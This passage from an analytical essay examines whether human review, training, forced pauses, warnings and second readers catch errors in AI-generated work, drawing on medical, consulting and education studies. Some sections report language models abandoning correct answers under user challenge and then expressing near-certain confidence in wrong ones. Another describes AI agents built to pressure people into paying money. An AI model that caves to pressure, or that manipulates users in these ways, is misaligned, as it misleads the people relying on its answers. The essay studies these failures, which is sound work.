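How much room a model has to reason affects both rates. In Lee's tests of small open models, challenging Qwen3-4B left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower when its replies were limited to 96 tokens. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

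The more accurate a draft is, the less likely indiscriminate challenges are to improve it, because it has more right answers to spoil. Suppose the cargo-bike manager challenges all 40 claims, and the assistant responds about as well as Sonnet 4.6 did in one of Huang and Zhang's tests. The researchers put a full calculation, sometimes containing a mistake, into the conversation and then disputed the answer. Under one of the objections, Sonnet corrected 57% of the wrong answers and gave up only 6% of the right ones.

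At those rates, the assistant would correct an average of 2.3 of the report's four errors and introduce errors into 2.2 of its 36 correct claims. The revised report would contain almost as many errors as the original. This scenario is optimistic because the test used a small set of arithmetic problems, and Huang and Zhang got less clear results on new ones.

But the manager can see which claims the assistant changed. On average it would change 4.4 claims, and about half of those would have been wrong originally, compared with one in ten in the whole report. A challenge can therefore help the manager decide what to verify, provided the manager then checks an independent source instead of accepting the new version. If the model were more likely to change a right answer than a wrong one, even the list of changed claims would be misleading.

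Claims that the assistant leaves unchanged can also be wrong. In this example, 1.7 errors would remain among 35.6 such claims, or about 5%. The calculation does not cover facts that are missing from the report.

A model's confidence after it changes its answer is also a poor guide to whether the new answer is right. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assigned to each answer before and after pressure. Models that abandoned a right answer usually gave the wrong one a probability near 100%, up from an average of 6% before the pressure.

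The useful part of a reply is what the user can check without trusting the model, such as a section number in the subsidy law or a new calculation. An apology or a firm assurance gives the manager nothing to check. Neutral questions are also safer, because a question like "When does the subsidy end, and where does it say so?" doesn't signal which answer the manager expects.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

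Checking can also make the results worse when the AI is more accurate than the person checking it, because a reviewer who overrules the AI may too often replace right answers with wrong ones. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis of a JAMA article, raises this possibility for physicians, who are sometimes unreliable judges of when to trust a model.

The objection had broad support before today's models existed. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on the people's results when they were better than the AI, but to fall short of the AI's results when it was better. These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because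 most of the experiments used older systems that made narrow predictions, such as whether a review was fake.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way for physicians and AI to work together would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyze a medical case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's and list where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering, while others answered first and could then revise their answers.

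| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources, such as medical databases and web search | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median. Both ways of using the AI were clearly better than conventional resources. Neither was better than the AI alone, and neither difference was statistically significant. The AI's score is based on only 30 answers, so the physicians may have lowered its accuracy by a few points or raised it slightly.

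An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4, and found no significant benefit for physicians. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new design. The physicians also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The order of work affected the AI as well. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen them, and 3% when it had not. This happened despite an instruction to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may therefore only be seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

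Chanda and colleagues' experiment supports the objection more directly. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who reviewed its answers were right in 608 (82.6%). The physicians reached the right answer in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, but reached a wrong answer in 67 where it was right. Accepting every answer from CORA would have produced 36 more correct decisions.

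The gap may be larger with stronger models. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. Such comparisons are weak evidence about ordinary practice, where physicians examine patients and have more information than a written case provides. They also don't test how a physician and a model perform together. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results for that combination. Reviews published in 2026 found that physicians with language models do better on average than physicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the benefit varies considerably between studies and the risk of bias is substantial.

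### Rare and costly errors

Defenders of human review can reply that average accuracy counts every error equally, although a few errors may do most of the harm. The cargo-bike report is 90% accurate before anyone checks it. Suppose the manager catches the error about the end of the subsidy, misses the other three and wrongly rejects three correct but minor claims. Accuracy falls to 85% (34 of 40 claims), but the company is still far better off because it avoids a loss of €500,000.

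The same reasoning applies to CORA. The physicians corrected 31 decisions and introduced errors into 67, so their review was worthwhile if the average error they caught would have done more than about 2.2 times as much harm as the average error they introduced (67 ÷ 31). That is easy to imagine, since the errors they caught could have been missed cancers and the ones they introduced could have been second-best creams. But the experiment used exam questions and didn't measure harm, so nobody knows whether the review was worthwhile.

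Everett and colleagues' trial also leaves unclear how serious the errors were. After physicians saw the AI's second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. All but one of the declines were by a single point on a four-point scale, but a point could stand for an unnecessary blood test or a dangerous delay. Everett and colleagues therefore call for estimates of how often such declines occur, how severe they are and how likely they are to harm patients.

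The reply therefore refutes the claim that a more accurate AI should always work unreviewed. It doesn't show that review protects against the worst errors, which would require people to be better at catching those than trivial ones. There is little evidence on this, and it isn't very encouraging. The workers who checked emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' study were much better at catching simple slips than misapplied definitions, and a misapplied definition can distort a company's total far more than a wrong final digit.

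The basis for a reviewer's disagreement also matters. A manager who rejects a sales forecast because it feels too high is relying on personal judgment, and will often be wrong if the model is better at forecasting. If the manager instead rejects the assumption of a five-year subsidy because the law ends the subsidy next March, the objection rests on the law. Even a reviewer much less able than the AI can improve its work this way, as long as the reviewer finds the right document and reads it correctly.

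## Whether training reduces over-reliance

The safeguard argument's third premise is that training can teach people both the skill and the habit of checking an AI's work. Some prominent failures involved trained people. Deloitte's team had learned about the technology's limits, and the Delaware lawyer whose brief contained false quotations taught courses on AI at his firm. But no one can count the errors that training prevented elsewhere, so testing the premise requires experiments.

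A course can change at least four things. Afterward, the cargo-bike manager might know that language models invent sources, feel more confident about judging a report, open more of the sources it cites, or discover that the subsidy ends next March. Only the last of these protects the company, and a course could achieve the first three without it.

### Consultants who learned to prompt

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first completed a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to continue without AI, to use GPT-4, or to use GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering, the craft of writing effective requests. The overview used videos and documents to explain and illustrate good ways to use the tool.

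The main task for 373 of the consultants was a business case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to fail. They had to advise a fictitious company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to hold all the necessary data, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 would get the case wrong if a consultant simply gave it the instructions, the data and the interviews.

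| | Recommended the right brand | Coherence of the memo (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.86 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.90 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and the overview | 60% | 7.33 | 26 minutes |

The people who graded the memos for coherence did not know which brand was right, and they gave the highest average score to the group that was wrong most often.

Both groups with GPT-4 did significantly worse than the group without it, but the 11-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups is less certain. Its p-value was between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on the analysis, so if the overview had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 11. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the group sizes, runs from 1 point in the overview's favor to 22 points against it. The overview probably did not help on this task and may have done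 harm. The difference in coherence between the two groups is about as uncertain.

The difference in time is statistically reliable. Consultants with the overview may have finished sooner because they checked less, or because better prompts gave them a usable memo more quickly.

In Dakan and Feller's terms, the overview taught description, and it seems to have taught it well. Among the other 385 consultants, who worked on product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, those given the overview scored slightly but significantly higher than those with GPT-4 alone (5.86 against 5.68 out of 10). But a good prompt makes a memo clearer and more persuasive whether or not the memo recommends the right brand. To catch the mistake, a consultant had to check the recommendation against the interviews. Better prompting could have helped with that too, for example by telling GPT-4 to look for interview evidence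 against its choice, but a consultant would have had to suspect that the interviews mattered to think of doing so.

Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute concludes in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) that companies should train people to exercise judgment instead of outsourcing it. That may be good advice, but the experiment didn't test it, because it only offered training in prompting. The result also comes from a single case, so it can't show how often training in prompting backfires. The researchers chose that case because a model from April 2023 failed at it, and a current model might well solve it.

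### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A longer course that covers evaluation as well as prompting might do better. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

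Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

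Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

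These averages understate the effect on the cases with errors, because three of the six cases had none. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it averaged only about 62% on the other three, a drop of 23 points.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice, which refutes the strongest version of the safeguard argument. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73%, but without training they might have scored the same or, say, 60%. Qazi and colleagues didn't need an untrained group because they were studying whether trained physicians are vulnerable.

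The 23-point gap also includes any benefit from correct advice, because the comparison group received it. Suppose the physicians would have scored 75% on the three affected cases without AI. Correct advice would then have raised their score by 10 points, and flawed advice would have lowered it by 13. If they would have scored 62% on their own, the flawed advice did no harm on average, and the whole gap came from the benefit of correct advice. To separate these effects, researchers would need six groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with no advice, correct advice or flawed advice.

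Two other medical studies also can't show whether training reduces over-reliance, because neither had an untrained group for comparison. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, all of them trained in AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that began with a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students still did not reliably distinguish the AI's helpful influence on their reasoning from its harmful influence, but they might have done worse without the lecture.

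### Trained and untrained people compared

Some experiments do compare people with and without training, though the training is usually short. In a 2022 study, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave some laypeople a tutorial on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance on the model for cases unlike those it had learned from, but only among people who were good at the task themselves. This fits the dependence argument, since acting on a warning that the model may be wrong takes some knowledge of the subject.

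*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes two other studies of brief texts that had encouraging results. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text about how the AI's performance drops on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reported that a five-minute AI literacy text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

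Puppart and Aru tested whether such a text would also work with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text also explained how ChatGPT works, its limits and risks, and how to use it wisely, and it included screenshots of hallucinations. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading it. All the students then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

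| | Longer text (19 students) | Brief introduction (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right solutions (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious of everything ChatGPT wrote. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well students told wrong solutions from right ones, was about 0.4 for those who read the longer text and 0.7 for the others, so there is no sign that the training improved it.

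When most of the output is right, general suspicion leads readers to reject many correct claims. At these rates, a trained reader of the cargo-bike report would catch about two of its four errors and reject 13 of its 36 correct claims, while an untrained reader would catch slightly fewer than two errors and reject seven correct claims. Peters and Scharlau similarly found that calling for skepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research center TRR 318.

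The paper's title still overstates the result. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on over-reliance runs from a reduction of about 27 points to an increase of about 13, so the trial can't rule out a large benefit. The trial also tested a text that people read in four minutes, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of a proper course.

Students who rejected a wrong solution could then pick another answer from four options. Across both groups, they picked the right one in only 22 of 69 cases, not much better than guessing. Puppart and Aru's measure of over-reliance would have fallen if the students had rejected more wrong solutions, even if hardly any had then solved the puzzle. Rejecting a false claim helps a manager because it can prompt a search for the truth, but the manager still has to find it.

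### A workshop on judging answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a course in discernment: a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils discussed common problems in AI answers, then practiced in small groups. For each exercise, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked for more if necessary.

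Two days later, the pupils and others who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a generic or incomplete answer. The pupils did not know this. They could use the prompt or write their own, and had to judge the chatbot's answer before writing a final answer in their own words.

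Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils, and the two groups accepted good prompts about equally often. The workshop pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, as they should. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other pupils.

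This is better evidence for the third premise than the Estonian trial, because the pupils became more critical mainly where they had reason to be. Part of the improvement may still be a general increase in doubt. Clerc and colleagues also calculated d′ for accepting good prompts and rejecting incomplete ones, and the two groups' scores (0.53 and 0.28) were not statistically significantly different.

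The assignment was not random either. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. The analysis covers 116 pupils and leaves out 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test and 19 who did not finish all six problems. These factors could easily produce a difference of one point in 20, but the much larger differences in how pupils used the chatbot are harder to explain this way.

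The task also resembles only part of what the cargo-bike manager has to do. An answer that lacks something important is like a report that omits the end of the subsidy. But the pupils could compare the prompt with the full problem, which they had on paper, while the manager has nothing at hand that reveals the omission. Clerc and colleagues also excluded checking facts against outside sources from the workshop, so they tested training in discernment but not in verification.

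### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people learned about language models by acting as a model being trained. They predicted the next token, imitated sample answers, and chose whichever of two responses a scoring system would rate higher. Some of the examples concerned manipulation and emotional appeals. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

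Each of the 274 participants then dealt with an AI agent that tried to influence them. One agent asked for donations to a charity, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and a booking assistant promoted certain hotels as "featured". The odds of giving in were 42% lower for people who had done the role-play. If half of the comparison group had given in, about 37% of the trained group would have. The effect is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of a 1% to 66% reduction in the odds.

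Declining to give to Save the Children shows that someone resisted persuasion, but not that they can catch errors, and a person who had become suspicious of all AI would have done well on this measure. There is a hint in the amounts that training made people more selective. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so they are weak evidence that the training improved people's judgment.

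The training may still be relevant to analytical work, since assistants also defend wrong answers persuasively, as GPT-4 did with the consultants. To test this directly, researchers could have an assistant defend both true and false claims and count how often trained and untrained people accepted each kind.

### AI knowledge and reliance

Far more people learn about AI through work and everyday use than through experimental courses. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security theme. Puppart and Aru cite the study as evidence that people who know more about AI are less likely to over-rely or under-rely on it.

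The relationship was nonlinear, however. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and leveled off among those with the most. If training has the same effect, a short introductory course could lead people who distrust AI to trust it too much. But the study compared different people, and those who know a lot about AI probably also differ in education and work experience.

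Puppart and Aru report that, in a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who described themselves as not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who described themselves as extremely familiar with it. This figure measures only agreement, so it doesn't distinguish between following good recommendations and following bad ones.

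Knowledge of AI can also increase reliance. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the plan for an experiment with programmers, cites a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. The AI improved their results on average, so delegating more was probably sensible. A change in reliance after a course is therefore not enough to judge whether the course worked.

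*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* predicts that people with more AI literacy will follow less bad advice, and will return to the AI more readily when its advice is good again, because they understand why it failed. For example, a coding assistant that has never seen a data file may invent the file's column names. A programmer who realizes this can supply the file, while one who concludes that the assistant is incompetent may ignore its next suggestion even if it is right.

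Knowledge of AI may also affect how people use it more than how much they use it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university. AI literacy predicted which type of user they were, from "strategic" users who kept control of their writing to "dependent" ones, who made up 4.5% of the students. Students who believed AI was more useful and easier to use tended to rely on it more heavily. The data are mostly self-reported and can't show whether AI literacy made students strategic or whether careful students learn more about AI.

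### Which outcomes training has changed

Training most reliably changes how much people believe they know. The Estonian students who read the longer text rated themselves better informed than the other students did about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, the topic most relevant to catching errors. The people who played the role of a language model rated their AI literacy at 55 out of 70, compared with 51 in the comparison group.

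The French pupils' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI had a correlation of only 0.01 with their scores on the science problems. The workshop clearly changed what the pupils did, but it changed their questionnaire answers very little. An evaluation that relied on the questionnaire would have missed most of the effect.

There is little evidence on how training affects confidence. The Estonian students were about equally sure of their answers whichever text they had read, averaging 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Fan and colleagues instead measured trust in AI, which fell about as much after the history video as after the role-play. A course might also make people overconfident, since Fernandes and colleagues found that people who gave themselves higher ratings for technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more.

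Training can quickly change how much people check, at least in the short term. After accepting an incomplete prompt, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for those who had not. In the hotel scenario, people who had done the role-play spent about a third longer with the booking assistant. But the Estonian students took no longer to decide after reading about ChatGPT's limits, and the consultants took less time after learning to prompt.

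Among pupils who attended the workshop, those who asked more follow-up questions after incomplete prompts also wrote better final answers. There was no such link in the other group, so the workshop may have taught pupils what to ask. However, pupils put all of these questions to the same chatbot, which does not count as verification, and two days is too short to establish a habit.

The results on catching errors are mixed. Chiang and Yin's tutorial helped people who were already good at the task, and the French workshop improved pupils' judgments of incomplete answers. In the Estonian trial, training clearly increased only the rejection of right answers. The more successful training gave people practice or dealt with the specific system they were about to use. That is a reasonable guide for designing a course, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that these features made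 the difference. None of the studies tested whether training helps people find a false claim in a long report where most claims are true and the evidence is elsewhere.

A suitable trial would need only about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point fall in over-reliance, if people vary as much as the Estonian students did. Anthropic could run one with its AI fluency courses by randomly choosing half of 500 applicants to start immediately, then testing all 500, including any who had dropped out, on planted errors before the other half began.

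## Forced pauses, warnings and independent review compared with skill

A training course has to change what people do weeks later, when they are busy and nobody is reminding them to be careful. Another approach is to change the tool or the workflow so that it prompts a check at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies of clinical diagnosis in which checklists and enforced pauses improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

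### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Such interruptions are called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and got the ingredient wrong a quarter of the time. In one forcing design, people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

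| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on the questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people using them still did far worse on these questions than people without AI. They did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no sign that answering first works better than simply waiting.

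The last row shows that forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion immediately, so forcing seems to have made them lose the benefit of some good advice.

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about five on the others, so it improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ 24). Only 10% of the cargo-bike report's claims are wrong. At the same rates, a pause before every claim would improve 0.8 decisions and spoil 1.8. These figures are rough, and choosing ingredients is very different from checking a report, but they suggest saving forced pauses for claims where a mistake would be expensive,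 such as the subsidy. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose using them only in the few cases where they would help most.

An assistant could also look for signs of carelessness before it interrupts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who over-relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without first trying to understand the task.

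Pauses also take time and reduce users' goodwill. Thirty seconds for each of 40 claims is 20 minutes, or €20 of the manager's time. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), and they resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses software by user ratings may therefore reject the features that help its staff resist wrong advice.

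Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call having a high need for cognition. They split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire.

| On questions the AI got wrong | Higher need for cognition: simple → forcing | Lower need for cognition: simple → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
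| Chose the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Chose the right ingredient and the best substitute | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the benefit went mostly to people who like to think hard, because the first and third rows show significant changes only for them. The second row doesn't fit that conclusion well, since both groups improved by similar amounts. A significant change in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other is also weak evidence that the groups differ. The people who like to think hard trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while the other group's ratings did not change significantly.

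### Forcing functions with language models

Later tests with language models are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and some did both. The rest only clicked a button to proceed.

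People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often. They did significantly better than people who considered what-if questions, but not significantly better than those who had no prompt. In a regression that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, the assumptions group had 55% lower odds of a correct assessment than the group without a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively is therefore weakly supported. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the people who answered them over-relied the most.

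Physicians have not clearly benefited from making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis. In Everett and colleagues' trial, those who did so scored no higher than those who saw the analysis first. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse.

Answering before reading the assistant's output also works better for a short question than for a 12-page report, because a manager who had to research the market before opening the report would save no time by using an assistant. A quicker version is for the manager to list what must be true for the expansion to be profitable before reading the report, so that the assistant's choice of topics does not influence the list.

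### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

Adding a warning is the easiest change to make to a tool. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other. Some students also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

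The title slightly overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from roughly halving the odds that a student changed the diagnosis to multiplying them by 2.6. These students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people give advice in similar experiments, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. A warning might have more effect on people who accept nearly all the advice they get. Both diagnoses were defensible, so the trial measured only agreement with ChatGPT.

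A more basic weakness of a fixed warning is that it appears beside true and false claims alike, so it can't help a reader tell which four of the 40 claims are wrong. Only a signal that varies from claim to claim could do that.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which all 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

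This is good evidence that a tool can help physicians already trained in AI. But the score covers all six cases, so the physicians may have rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both. The benefit could also have come from either part of the display. The researchers planted the errors themselves, and three other models may easily detect planted errors but make the same errors that ChatGPT makes on its own.

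Showing people an AI's confidence can make their answers less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with various kinds of AI assistance. When the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict and confidence reduced their odds of a correct answer by 30% compared with having no help. Seeing its evidence, reasoning and verdict reduced the odds by 54%. Formats that left out the verdict did no significant harm, though their estimated effects were also slightly negative. It may be safer to show readers the evidence and let them reach their own verdict.

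Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept a model's wrong answers when it expressed doubt in phrases like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrase. Such phrases help only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong, and Ahuja's results make it doubtful that a model does this in work like a market report.

### Making checks cheaper

Another option is to make checking so easy that skipping it saves little effort. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers if they also got an explanation that was easy to check. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) draw the lesson that explanations help only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile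 than trusting it.

A maze suits this approach unusually well, because anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it runs into a wall. Radiology is a harder test. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, who varied how a language model presented its diagnoses to physicians. Step-by-step reasoning worked best, improving accuracy by 12.2% over no AI and by 7.2% over the answer alone. Physicians were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to them.

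This seems to conflict with the fact-checking experiment, where showing reasoning with a verdict did harm. But the harm occurred when the AI was wrong, whereas Spitzer and colleagues' figures average over right and wrong advice. Radiologists can also check each step of an explanation against the image in front of them, which is much easier than checking an explanation that refers to evidence the reader hasn't seen.

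For the cargo-bike report, a good interface could show the growth rate as a formula, so the manager would see 6,000 ÷ 40,000 next to the claim of 25%. It could also open the subsidy law at the relevant clause. Links to sources are imperfect, since displayed citations also led some physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study to give up right answers. And an interface can attach a link only to something in the report, so links reveal a missing fact only if a page they open happens to contain it.

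### Prompts to reflect

Some tools ask writers to think about how much they are taking from an AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a light version of this with 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote short personal texts with an AI that suggested wording. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, which the researchers based on GPT-4o's answers to survey questions on subjects such as trust and religion. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the text that came from the AI by an average of 20%.

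The chart probably worked by making people more wary in general, since most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with the values in it. Such wariness may be desirable in a personal essay, where writers want to sound like themselves. In a market report, though, a manager can rewrite the assistant's sentences in their own words and still carry over every error.

Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. They tested it on only four people, and the results suggest that it made them more aware of what they were reusing. The editor measures resemblance but not accuracy, so a correct figure copied from the AI would count against the writer as much as a false one.

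Anthropic's discernment-nudge skill is closer to what an analyst needs. A skill is a set of instructions that a user installs in Claude. This one has Claude recognize when it has finished a complex task, such as a report on workers in Philadelphia, and suggest further checks before the user leaves the chat. Anthropic tested it with a few companies and reports only that "directional evidence" suggests pauses in the workflow increase discernment. Anthropic gives no numbers and describes no comparison group, so the size of any effect is unknown. The company says it plans to study the skill's effect on organizations.

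Nudges may help users catch mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to make users reason about an AI's answer helped them recognize flawed claims. A nudge to check when the subsidy ends could save the cargo-bike company a great deal of money. But Claude has to come up with the question, and if it left the end date out of its report, it may leave it out of its suggestions too. Users can also ignore nudges, unlike forced pauses, and they may learn to do so if most nudges reveal nothing useful, a problem known in hospitals as alert fatigue.

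### Why a second reader needs different errors

A second reader, whether an AI or a colleague, is useful for catching the errors that the first reader misses. How many it catches depends on how good the second reader is and on whether the two readers tend to miss the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship:

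share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each reader accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. When the mistakes are independent, ρ is zero and the second term disappears.

Suppose a company's reports contain 1,000 false claims a year. The first reader misses 10% of them and the second misses 5%.

| How the readers' mistakes are related | Correlation (ρ) | False claims both miss |
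|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 5 |
| Moderately correlated | 0.26 | 22 |
| More strongly correlated | 0.36 | 29 |
| The second misses only claims the first also misses | 0.69 | 50 |

If the two readers miss errors independently, the second reduces the number that survive from 100 to five. If their misses overlap fully, the second still reduces the number to 50, but only because it is the better reader. If the better reader had gone first, the other would have caught nothing new.

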